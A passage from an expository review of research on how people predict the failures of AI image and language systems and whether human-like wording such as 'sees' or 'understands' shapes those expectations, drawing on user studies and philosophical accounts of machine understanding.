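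News reports can't supply these figures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, lists another false Omnilert alert, at Parkville High School. But it groups similar cases under the first one reported, so the number of entries isn't the number of failures. People also don't report the times a system correctly ignores a harmless object such as a crisp packet. Detectors can also miss guns. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gun, but no court has ruled on the claim. Making a detector less sensitive would prevent some false alerts but risk missing more guns.

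A single well-documented incident can disprove a general expectation. The Tempe record shows that a system can detect an object for more than five seconds without keeping track of where the object is going, and how this happened. It doesn't show how often the same failure occurred on other trips, and Uber has since changed the part of the software responsible.

Incidents rarely include a fair comparison with people. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, but the actual operator was looking away. In Baltimore County, the gun-detection software monitors more than 7,000 cameras, which no team of guards could watch as continuously. To compare the software with people, researchers would have to give both the same footage, including many hours in which nothing happens, and count the false alarms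 and missed guns of each.

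## What people expect of a model, and whether wording changes it

Few people who use image software ever see a fair comparison between it and a person, so they have to guess where it will fail. The word "sees" may mislead them into expecting the software to fail where a person would. But they might expect that of any program that names things in pictures, however someone describes it. If so, a hospital that replaced "the network sees a tumour" with "the network gives this scan a high tumour score" would describe the network more accurately but wouldn't correct its staff's expectations. Researchers have studied whether people expect machines to err as people do, and whether human-like wording is the reason, but mostly in separate experiments, many of which used text instead of pictures.

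### Cognitive anthropomorphism

Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people treat computers socially, much as they treat other people. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) extends the idea from social behaviour to thinking. Cognitive anthropomorphism is the expectation that an AI system has the same kind of intelligence as a person. The paper is a commentary that compares decades of research on human classification with the behaviour of image classifiers. It explains why the expectation would often be wrong, but doesn't measure how many people hold it.

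A network's labels can be more specific than the ones people would use. People usually say "pliers" rather than "tool" or "needle-nose pliers". The network VGG-16 had labels for more than 100 kinds of dog but none for "dog", so it had to name a breed even for a dog unlike any it had learned. When a person says "Chesapeake Bay retriever", we assume they know something about breeds and would have said "dog" if they weren't sure. A breed name from VGG-16 is no sign of expertise, because the network didn't have that option.

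People can often tell that a blurred shape is a person even when they can't make out the person's age, but blur can severely impair a classifier. A user who submits a blurred photograph may expect the model to miss only the details, when it may get the label completely wrong.

Mueller accepts that thinking of a classifier as a person can be a useful first guess. Where the guess fails, developers could make the system behave more as people expect, teach users where it fails, or design an interface that shows more about how the system reached an answer. Researchers have tried the last two remedies in experiments with pictures.

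### Predicting a model's answers about pictures

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, asked people to predict how a model would behave. The model answered questions about pictures by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. They nicknamed it Vicki and told participants it was an AI trained to answer questions about images. In one task, 88 people saw pictures and questions and predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

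People correctly predicted whether the model would succeed 59.9% of the time, slightly less than the 61.5% they would have scored by always predicting success. They expected it to succeed on about 75% of the questions. With successes and failures weighted equally, people scored 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures imply that they foresaw about 79% of the model's right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. For example, they often expected it to count correctly, although it was poor at counting and tended to answer "2".

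Another 173 people tried to guess the model's exact answer and succeeded 24.8% of the time. Always guessing "yes", its most common answer, would have scored 15.8%. In 300 of the 1,000 cases, the researchers had paired a picture with a random question, so the question might ask what the people were doing in a picture with no people. A person would point this out, but the model had to choose from its list of answers and might pick "eating".

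Feedback helped people predict the model much better. New participants each saw a single question with 100 different pictures, and some of them were shown the model's result after each of the first 50. On the remaining 50, those who had received feedback predicted success or failure with about 76% accuracy, compared with 63% for those who had not. They guessed the exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21%. Some of what they learned was simply the model's habits, such as its tendency to answer "no" when asked whether it was raining. But always giving the model's most common answer to each question would have been right only 31% of the time, so they had also learned something about how its answers varied with the picture. Only 14 people took each version of each task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

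The researchers showed some participants how confident the model was in its top five answers, and others a map of the parts of the picture that most affected its answer. Neither group did significantly better than participants who had only feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in these explanations that weren't there.

Feedback was less effective in an experiment by Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*. Their classifier separated baseball-related pictures from others, mostly of other sports. It was more than 90% accurate overall, but the researchers chose pictures so that it was right on 14 of every 20. They asked 149 people to predict its answer to 60 pictures, and revealed the actual answer each time. After the first 20, one group also saw the four pictures closest to each new one in the features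 the network had extracted.

| Pictures | Correct predictions, picture only | Correct predictions, group later shown similar pictures | Always expecting the classifier to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 14 |
| Second 20 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14 |
| Third 20 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 14 |

The similar pictures helped, mainly when most of them belonged to the category that the classifier chose. Even so, after 40 rounds of feedback, people who saw them barely beat a strategy that doesn't involve looking at the pictures. The extra pictures also made people worse at judging for themselves whether a picture was baseball. This group was right about 98.9% of the pictures in the first round, but only about 93% in the later rounds.

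People may have learned faster in the earlier experiment because each dealt with only one question. The model's habits with that question were easier to spot than a classifier's mistakes across 60 varied scenes. People may therefore learn to predict an image system fairly well if they use it for one narrow job, but not if they use it for many different ones.

Neither experiment compared people's predictions with how hard each picture was for people, so participants could have missed the failures because they expected human-like mistakes or because they expected few mistakes of any kind. In earlier work by the group behind the Glasgow study, people did tend to credit the classifier with aspects of their own visual processes. Some of the participants who predicted better in the 2022 study revised such ideas. One decided that the field and uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and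 gloves.

### Judging a machine by human difficulty

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) directly tested for human projection, their term for judging how well a machine will do on a task by how hard the task is for people. They used 414 text problems from school mathematics tests, none of which depended heavily on pictures, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty for people.

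The researchers asked 911 people how likely ChatGPT was to solve various problems, and asked 222 others the same about a randomly chosen person. Predictions for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the problems easiest for people to 65% on the hardest, while predictions for a person fell from 85% to 30%. People expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Predictions may have fallen less steeply for ChatGPT because people only partly judged it by human standards. Or people may have thought of it as a very good mathematician, since the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people gave predictions that fell at nearly the same rate as those for ChatGPT.

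Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one other problem and revised a prediction. How much their expectations changed depended on how hard the problem was for people. The researchers estimated that a success on a typical hard problem raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than a success on a typical easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered them about five points more than a failure on a hard one.

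A made-up example with pictures shows how this can mislead. An observer thinks a new model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model answers 80% of questions correctly and a weak one 50%, and half of the questions are easy for people. The observer assumes that the model finds the same questions hard as people do:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 99% | 61% | 80% |
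| Weak model | 81% | 19% | 50% |

The model now miscounts the legs of a wolf, an easy question. On the observer's assumption, a strong model would fail such a question 1% of the time and a weak one 19% of the time. Because both kinds of model seemed equally likely beforehand,

P(strong | failure) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19) = 0.05

The observer's estimate of the model's overall accuracy therefore falls from 65% to 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 50% = 51.5%.

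Suppose the model's failures are in fact unrelated to how hard people find the questions. A strong model would then fail any question 20% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, so after one failure the chance that the model is strong is 0.20/0.70, or about 29%. An observer who knew this would estimate an accuracy of 58.6%. If the model is strong, both observers' estimates are too low, but the one based on human difficulty is seven points lower. The same mistake can also make people too optimistic. After one success on a hard question, the observer who relies on human difficulty would expect 72.9% accuracy, while the one who ignores it would expect 68.5%.

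An adult who can't count a wolf's legs probably can't do much harder things either, so the first observer's inference would be right for a person. The mistake is to assume that it also holds for a model. How much this mistake matters depends on how far a model's difficulties differ from ours. Results from the 2023 version of ChatGPT don't establish that for current image models, but the difference has been large on some pictures, such as the altered ones in the CounterCount test.

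Dreyfuss and Raux found a related effect with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers from the chatbot that were useless to the person who had asked. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, and the other saw equally useless answers that seemed unreasonable. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat would be a reasonable mistake, but advice on baby food would not. When the researchers offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so an odd mistake was a poor reason to avoid it.

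### From one answer to the next

People also have to decide which tasks a success or failure is relevant to. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this with text questions. They define the human generalization function as

b(x | x′, f)

which stands for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing how it answered question x′. They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to puzzles.

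For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one didn't change people's expectations about how it would answer the other. A small language model trained on people's judgements could predict fairly well when expectations would change. It predicted that people would change their minds more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still give its users more wrong answers if they generalise wrongly about what it can do. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. If users give the first model only arithmetic, it always succeeds. If they conclude that the second can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it fails a third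 of the time.

To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the belief that it would be right, and α sets how much wrong answers count. The researchers averaged this over many questions and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. With equal weight on right and wrong answers, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, as they might for a very cautious user, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379.

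The second result is weaker than it sounds. The best score in that setting was only 0.392, for the much smaller model Alpaca. The researchers also used their small language model to predict people's beliefs, rather than observing people using GPT-4. When errors count so heavily, the score mostly reflects how doubtful people would have been about the questions the model got wrong. So although GPT-4 made fewer errors, its users would have been slightly too confident about the questions it got wrong.

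*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. This is in some tension with Vafa's finding that most answers didn't change people's expectations about other questions, since people who think all abilities are related should learn something from each answer. In both studies, though, people had trouble working out which things a system could and couldn't do.

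People also project when there is no right answer and so nothing to call difficult. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave people economic decisions, for instance about risk or fairness, and then asked what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. For every decision, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choice. People's predictions also resembled their own choices. The researchers describe a person's prediction as

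prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI choice − average human choice)

Someone with accurate expectations would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose that people on average invest $50 in something risky, the AI invests $80, and you would invest $30. If your ρ is 0.4 and your r is 0.3, you would predict that the AI invests 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × (80 − 50) = $51, which is $29 too low.

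He and colleagues found that people projected their own choices onto GPT-4o about as much as onto other people, but predicted other people's choices more accurately. Those with more experience of generative AI were no better at predicting the model's choices. The study did not test whether the same holds for pictures. If it does, people may judge an image system by what they find easy to see, so a radiologist and a patient could have different expectations of the same network.

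### When errors on easy tasks made little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find that people were less willing to use an AI tool that failed on easy tasks than one that failed equally often on hard tasks. They had expected this difference, which would follow if people treated an easy failure as a particularly bad sign. They showed 577 people how an AI tool did at drawing ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complicated.

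People then said how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a questionnaire, people's expectations of how useful AI would be did drop more after easy errors. In a further analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

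This is a good reason to doubt that odd failures always put people off, but it doesn't show that people ignore how hard a task is for humans. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, easy errors could have lowered bids by up to about three cents, as much as two additional errors did. Averaging could also have hidden an effect, because someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might sensibly bid less for those and more for complicated ones, leaving the average unchanged.

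The participants also had more evidence than those who had seen ChatGPT attempt a single mathematics problem. They saw ten results in order of difficulty or in reverse, so the pattern was easy to notice. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool that differs from them, such as a calculator, as long as they can tell where it will fail. In that case, people would base their expectations on what humans find difficult mainly when they know little about a system, as is often true of someone who has only heard that it "sees".

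### Descriptions with and without human-like wording

None of these results shows where the expectations come from. In Glasgow's experiment, people were bad at predicting what a "classifier" would do, even though that word is fairly technical. To find out whether wording matters, researchers need to describe the same system in different ways to different people.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote two short descriptions of each of 16 invented products, such as a legal adviser and a delivery vehicle. One description used human-like terms and the other didn't. Each human-like version portrayed the product in one of four ways: as thinking, as acting with intention, as having biological parts such as neurons, or as communicating. The researchers note that saying a machine "sees" both borrows from biology and suggests that it thinks.

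The 954 participants chose between pairs of similar products, one with a human-like description and one without. When asked which product they would trust for themselves, they chose the one with the human-like description 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times, or 51% to 49%. When asked which would give its users better results, they again split 51% to 49%. Neither difference was statistically significant. With almost 5,000 choices for each question, the average effect of the wording was probably no more than a few choices in a hundred.

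Preferences varied somewhat by product, and an average can hide opposite effects. In the first of two studies, people tended to prefer wording that portrayed recommendation systems and personal assistants as thinking. In the second study, where this wording described tutoring and shopping products, the preference disappeared. People still tended to prefer human-like descriptions of personal assistants, though these now portrayed the assistants as acting with intention, so the kind of product may have mattered more than the kind of wording. The researchers made many such comparisons, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

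One participant read a description of DermAI Scan, an invented online diagnosis product, that contained no human-like wording. This person still expected the product to make fewer mistakes because it worked with photographs. Others explained their choices by describing what would happen if a product failed, for example saying that they trusted AI to transport goods but not people. Someone can choose a product for such reasons and still expect it to make human-like mistakes, so we can learn little from the experiment about which expectations human-like wording invites.

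In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), participants read a longer text, seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, again in one of two versions. The human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, losing control of AI, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

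The researchers analysed 815 people's answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, weakly favoured an effect on one and was inconclusive on five.

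A single session was enough to change some views. Of the 815 participants, 97 read a text about the dangers of AI instead, and they became much more negative about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing. At least for these opinions, a text's claims seem to have mattered more than whether it used human-like words. Hou and colleagues caution that repeated exposure to human-like wording over a longer time could still have an effect. Their participants had presumably also encountered human-like descriptions of AI for years before the experiment, and a few plainly worded pages might not undo the expectations they had formed.

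### A name, a logo and a typing effect

Dreyfuss and Raux got a clearer effect by changing both the AI's appearance and how they described it. One group worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its sample answers. The instructions described its behaviour in the active voice. The other group worked with a "black box" that had no human features and was described in the passive voice.

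Both groups chose whether people or an AI should solve the same mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easier type and 23% of the harder type, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI. Participants made 60 practice choices, learning each time whether their pick had succeeded, and then chose who would solve ten more problems of each type.

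| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both types | 34% | 15% |
| People for easier problems, AI for harder ones | 55% | 73% |

People who worked with the AI called Morgan were more likely than the black-box group to use it for everything, including the problems that people solved better than it did. Their beliefs about how well it did on the two types of problem were also more closely related, as we would expect if they thought it had one general level of ability. In the black-box group, these beliefs were unrelated by the end.

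The experiment can't show whether the name, the logo, the typing effect or the grammar mattered most, or whether only the combination had an effect. The description "black box" may also have made people more cautious, because it suggests something that nobody understands. The group given that description did start with lower expectations of the AI, but the difference in final choices remained when the researchers took this into account.

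The sample was small, with groups of 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed fewer people using the black box for everything, but it did not show more of them choosing the best policy. The researchers think many people in that earlier sample misjudged which problems were harder for humans, so they labelled the two types "grade school" and "high school" for the later sample.

The mistake also had little effect on the expected score. On 20 problems, using the AI for everything would give about 13.2 correct answers, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. A participant who noticed only how often Morgan succeeded would have had little reason to change strategy.

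### What the experiments measured

None of the studies both changed the wording or appearance of an AI and asked people to predict visual errors.

| Study | What the system did | What people were asked | Compared different descriptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Answered questions about pictures | Whether it would be right, or its exact answer | No |
| Glasgow and colleagues | Labelled pictures | Which label it would give | No |
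| Dreyfuss and Raux, predictions | Solved mathematics problems in text | How likely it was to succeed | No |
| Vafa and colleagues | Answered text questions | How one answer changed their expectations | No |
| He and colleagues | Made economic choices in text | What it would choose | No |
| Anthis and colleagues | Drew diagrams from text | What they would pay to use it | No |
| Inie and colleagues | Various tasks, as invented products | Which product they would trust | Yes |
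| Hou and colleagues | Produced text or recommendations | Their views on AI and society | Yes |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, Morgan | Solved mathematics problems in text | Whether to use it or a person | Yes, along with its appearance |

Asking people whether they trust a product, or what they think of AI's effects on society, is a poor way to learn which visual errors they expect. Two people may both trust a skin-diagnosis app, though one expects it to fail on blurred photographs and the other on rare diseases. Someone may also worry about losing control of AI without knowing whether a network can recognise a silhouette. A description could therefore change which mistakes people expect while their trust stays the same. It could also affect trust without helping anyone predict mistakes.

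The evidence that people expect machines to behave like humans is considerably stronger than the evidence that words such as "sees" cause this expectation. Most of the direct evidence for the expectation comes from studies of text, but experiments with pictures at least show that people are bad at predicting a model's visual failures. The best estimate is that the wording of a short description has a small effect on people's trust and opinions. Its effect on which mistakes they expect a model to make is unknown.

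Chandrasekaran's first task could be adapted to test this. Researchers could tell half of the participants that a model "sees" what is in a picture and the other half that it computes a score for each possible answer, then compare how many of the model's failures each group foresees. The pictures would need to include some that are easy for people but hard for the model, such as animals with an extra leg, and some that are hard for people but easy for the model. If "sees" encourages people to judge the model by human difficulty, the first group should be more confident that the model will succeed on the pictures people find easy, and less confident on those people find hard.

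## How researchers should describe what a model does

Nobody yet knows whether the word "sees" changes which mistakes people expect from a model, but researchers still have to describe their systems. Whether a system "understands" is harder to check than whether it "sees", because people can agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether it understands.

### What "understands" can mean

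Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances for particular times, such as one second and two seconds. EQUATION computes

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than the table for the times that the table covers. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%.

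One scientist may conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scores higher, and another that EQUATION does because it contains the relation between time and distance. They agree on the scores but disagree about whether understanding consists of scoring high or whether a high score is only evidence of it.

Anyone who uses the programs needs to know where each one fails. If a user enters 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP's table of whole seconds has no entry. If every test question was about a time in the table, but half of the questions in later use were about other times, LOOK-UP's accuracy would fall to about 42%, while EQUATION's would probably stay near 76%.

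On what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, understanding depends on a system's internal structures, such as a representation of how the parts of something are related. EQUATION has such a representation and LOOK-UP doesn't. It is hard to decide which structures count and to find them reliably. A structure might also have no effect on behaviour. If someone kept misapplying Newton's law of gravitation, we would hesitate to say they understood it, even if researchers found the law encoded in their brain.

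On an ability-based account, a system's understanding is what it can do. EQUATION also understands better on this account, provided that the test includes new times. But it is hard to know how far to generalise from a test. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general or only those in a vacuum. The two accounts can also lead to different conclusions about real systems. One model trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

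Some philosophers add that a system can't understand strawberries, however well it performs, unless its history connects it to real ones. For example, when a classifier trained on ImageNet labels a picture "class 949", the number refers to strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Others say that understanding requires experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter "you don't know what love is" means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she can define the word. No measure of experience is widely accepted, so researchers can't yet check this requirement in a machine.

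Chen and colleagues suggest that ability matters most for a tool, internal structure for a system we study to learn about chess or the mind, and perhaps history or experience for a therapist or companion. A hospital that wants to detect tumours should therefore care mainly about ability, though evidence about a network's internal structure can still help it judge how the network will do on images it hasn't been tested on.

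### Checking a claim about understanding

Chen and colleagues propose five steps for checking such a claim:

1. Specify the system.
2. Specify what the system is supposed to understand.
3. State which account of understanding applies, with any requirement about history or experience.
4. Check whether the evidence suits that account and supports so broad a claim. If it doesn't, narrow the claim.
5. State whether the system understands the thing in question.

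Researchers should first specify which system they are describing, because "the system" could mean a type of network, one trained version, that version with access to tools, or the version together with the people who use it. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, did much better on the BabyVision puzzles with a code interpreter than without one, so a claim about what it understands is incomplete without the set-up.

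GPT-6.1 Terra's correct answers about the five-legged wolf would not justify a headline announcing that AI now understands animal anatomy. Such a headline would generalize to AI from one model used with particular settings. On an ability-based account, correct answers are the right kind of evidence, but repeated runs with one picture can't support a claim about anatomy, or even about legs in general. They show only that GPT-6.1 Terra counted the legs in this picture correctly every time. On a model-based account, the answers would be indirect evidence at best, and researchers would have to look inside the model.

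Two people can follow all five steps and still disagree, because the steps don't determine which account to use. But they will at least know whether they need another experiment or have defined the word differently.

### Avoiding mental words until a system earns them

In 1976, Drew McDermott warned programmers against calling parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL, labels he named wishful mnemonics. He advised researchers to rename UNDERSTAND as G0034, then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 "implements some part of understanding" (quoted in Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples, a program that recorded happiness as a state of mind. If we replace STATE-OF-MIND with G1073, the program only links the word "happiness" to an arbitrary code.

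The same test works on an image classifier. Suppose a developer changes the name of an output from "tumour" to "output 3" and tells a doctor that output 3 was 0.94 for a scan. The doctor will ask how often output 3 is that high in patients who have a tumour. The question was just as necessary when the output was called "tumour", but that name made it easy to forget.

Mitchell finds wishful mnemonics in the names of tests too, such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs beat people on such tests, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell also rejects the defence that experts use such words only as shorthand, because the public hears them too and they can shape how experts think. As evidence, Mitchell quotes several experts, including a researcher who said that the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win".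 The quotations show that experts talk this way, but not that it affects their thinking.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticises "suggestive definitions", in which researchers give a technical meaning to a word that already has an everyday one, such as "curiosity" or "reading comprehension". Readers then assume the everyday meaning applies, though no one has argued that it does. Once the term is established, later papers confuse readers whether they use it or replace it. The practice can also hide a lack of progress. For example, "language understanding" was once a grand challenge for the field, but came to mean making accurate predictions on particular collections of text.

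One of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples is a claim of "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". The classifier had a low error rate on test pictures that resembled its training pictures, whereas dermatologists have to cope with unpredictable changes in their work. Lipton and Steinhardt are less critical of a claim of human-level performance that was limited to the ImageNet task. They would also keep some human-like terms, if properly qualified, to record what inspired an idea.

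Watson (2019), in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people greatly overstate how closely deep networks resemble human thought. In one example, moving Kim Kardashian's mouth and one eye to the wrong places in a photograph improved a network's prediction. This example is now dated, because some later networks are sensitive to how parts are arranged. Watson finds closer parallels to human reasoning in some simpler statistical methods. Still, Watson concludes that human-like rhetoric about AI is "at best misleading and at worst downright dangerous", partly because it makes it harder to think clearly about ethical problems.

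Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that a system "recognises" something, "ignores" something or makes a "mistake". They advise writers to state what people use a system to do, often with the system's input and output, and to say what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". This keeps the people involved in the description. "The AI mistook a crisp packet for a gun" leaves out the reviewers in Baltimore County who cancelled the alert and the principal who reported it anyway.

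They also argue that human-like wording promotes misplaced trust. Inie's own experiment with invented products found almost no such effect on average, so accuracy and responsibility are better reasons for their policy. Technical wording can also mislead, because listeners can easily mistake a score, such as the 90% in the Baltimore case, for the probability that there was a gun.

### A standard that people also fail

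Critics who refuse to say that a machine recognises or understands may be judging it by a standard that people don't meet. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, which means judging other minds or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Psychologists have found a good deal of evidence against the flattering things we tend to believe about ourselves, for instance that we learn from one example, know why we made a decision and are unaffected by our surroundings.

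The complaint that networks need far more examples than children do depends on how examples are counted. An infant's ten minutes of play with a new toy could be counted as one example, but Buckner notes that people take in at least 10 to 12 distinct images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes. The brain may also replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner concludes that the episode could fairly count as tens of thousands of examples. That seems generous, because successive views of one toy are much alike. It also doesn't remove the whole difference, since the networks that matched three-year-olds on broken outlines had learned from more objects than a child could have seen.

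Buckner has a stronger reply to the complaint that networks are opaque. When researchers computed pictures to excite neurons in a live monkey, the results were just as strange as the mixtures, such as a "pig-snail", that a similar method often produces for a network's units. Critics have taken the network pictures as a sign of alien processing. People also often reconstruct the reasons for their own decisions, so a doctor's plausible explanation of a diagnosis may not give its actual cause.

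*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways researchers can judge machines unfairly. One is auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a failure always shows a lack of ability, even though something else about the test may have caused it. For example, people beat language models in a 2022 comparison that used sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in 2023, the models did as well as people or better.

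Mechanistic chauvinism means dismissing a machine's success because the machine works differently from us. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition that no human uses. If the method works on any new pair of numbers, they see no reason to deny that the model can add. A table of memorised sums would not count as being able to add, because it would fail on new ones.

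Researchers have some reason to compare models with people, who are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and who write the text that models learn from. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for research, but not as a list of conditions that a machine has to satisfy. They point out that if we define an ability partly by its biological basis, no experiment could ever show that a computer has it.

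These arguments refute the claim that a network can't recognise tumours because it doesn't work like a radiologist. They do less to justify the word "sees" in a report to a hospital, which needs to know how well the network will do on the hospital's own images. Radiologists miss tumours too, but we already know to worry when they are tired or hurried, whereas without further information we wouldn't know that a left-right marker in the image might affect the network.

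### Using mental words where they predict behaviour

When we say that a phone "thinks" we are in the car park, we are taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means interpreting a thing's behaviour as though it were a rational agent. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), Dennett held that this is the most effective way to predict and explain what some systems do. On this view, researchers may use a mental word if it helps them predict a system's behaviour, without first working out what is happening inside it.

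The policy works quite well for the five-legged wolf. Saying that Qwen3.8-27B took the animal for an ordinary dog is far more useful than describing the model's weights, because we can then predict that it will answer "four" and even that it will list two front legs and two hind ones.

But several mental descriptions may fit the same behaviour, so researchers have to compare them. In the CounterCount test, for example, "the model counts the parts" and "the model recalls the usual number" predict the same answers for ordinary pictures. For the edited pictures, "counts" predicts about half of the models' answers and "recalls" about 38% (three quarters of the errors), so neither describes these models well as a group.

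The main objection is that a system can behave as if it were intelligent without being intelligent. John Searle imagined a person in a closed room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Ned Block imagined a machine that mimics intelligence using look-up tables. The intentional stance might predict the behaviour of both very well, but Searle and Block thought it wrong to credit them with understanding or intelligence.

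A defender of the stance can reply that real tables don't contain every answer. "LOOK-UP knows how far things fall" is a good guide until someone enters 2.5 seconds, which is not in the table, and then the policy itself requires us to drop the description. If a table could answer every possible question, we would never have that reason to drop it. Whether such a table understood would still matter to a philosopher with a model-based account, but not to someone who only wanted the answers.

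The objection is stronger against finite systems that people have hardly tested, and the systems people most want to describe are often new. A description may fit every case so far and give no sign of where it will fail. Successful predictions therefore justify using a mental word only for the kinds of cases researchers have tried.

### Giving mental words a stated meaning and limits

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) accepts describing machines in human terms as harmless shorthand, as long as nobody takes it too seriously. For example, we may say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, but we don't mean it literally. But language models behave so much like people that users can forget they are using shorthand. Shanahan therefore recommends that we keep reminding ourselves how a system works before we describe it in human terms.

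Shanahan notes that when a vision-language model describes a picture as showing a dog, its words may be connected with the dog or with something that often appears alongside dogs, such as a kennel, depending on the system. This example suggests how a researcher could give "sees the dog" a definite meaning, by reporting that the model's answer changes when someone edits the dog out of the picture but stays the same when someone edits out the kennel. Readers would then know what the researcher had tested, and that "sees" didn't imply the model could count the dog's legs.

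In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) is concerned with how we should use words. "Language models do not literally have beliefs" is short for the claim that "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. The word applies most naturally when someone goes to look at a pot, finds out whether it is full, and then acts on what they found. Shanahan rejects many readers' interpretation of the 2022 paper, that language models merely predict the next word and could never have beliefs.

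By that measure, "belief" fits a bare language model poorly, which only computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and fits a chatbot somewhat better. Shanahan thinks even less caution is needed with models that accept pictures, use tools or control a robot. This is a change of emphasis from 2022, when he advised as much caution about robots as about other systems. A model that zooms in on a picture dozens of times before answering does something a little like going to look at the pot, though it can't walk round the object or check behind it.

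Readers often see a term without its definition, because the definition is in the middle of a paper and they read only the abstract or a news report. Lipton and Steinhardt note that popular articles later described image classifiers as surpassing human abilities, even though at least one paper had carefully limited its claim to the ImageNet task.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common human-like wording is in abstracts. They used a language model to estimate how naturally "he" or "she" could replace the name of a system in a sentence, compared with "it":

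A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

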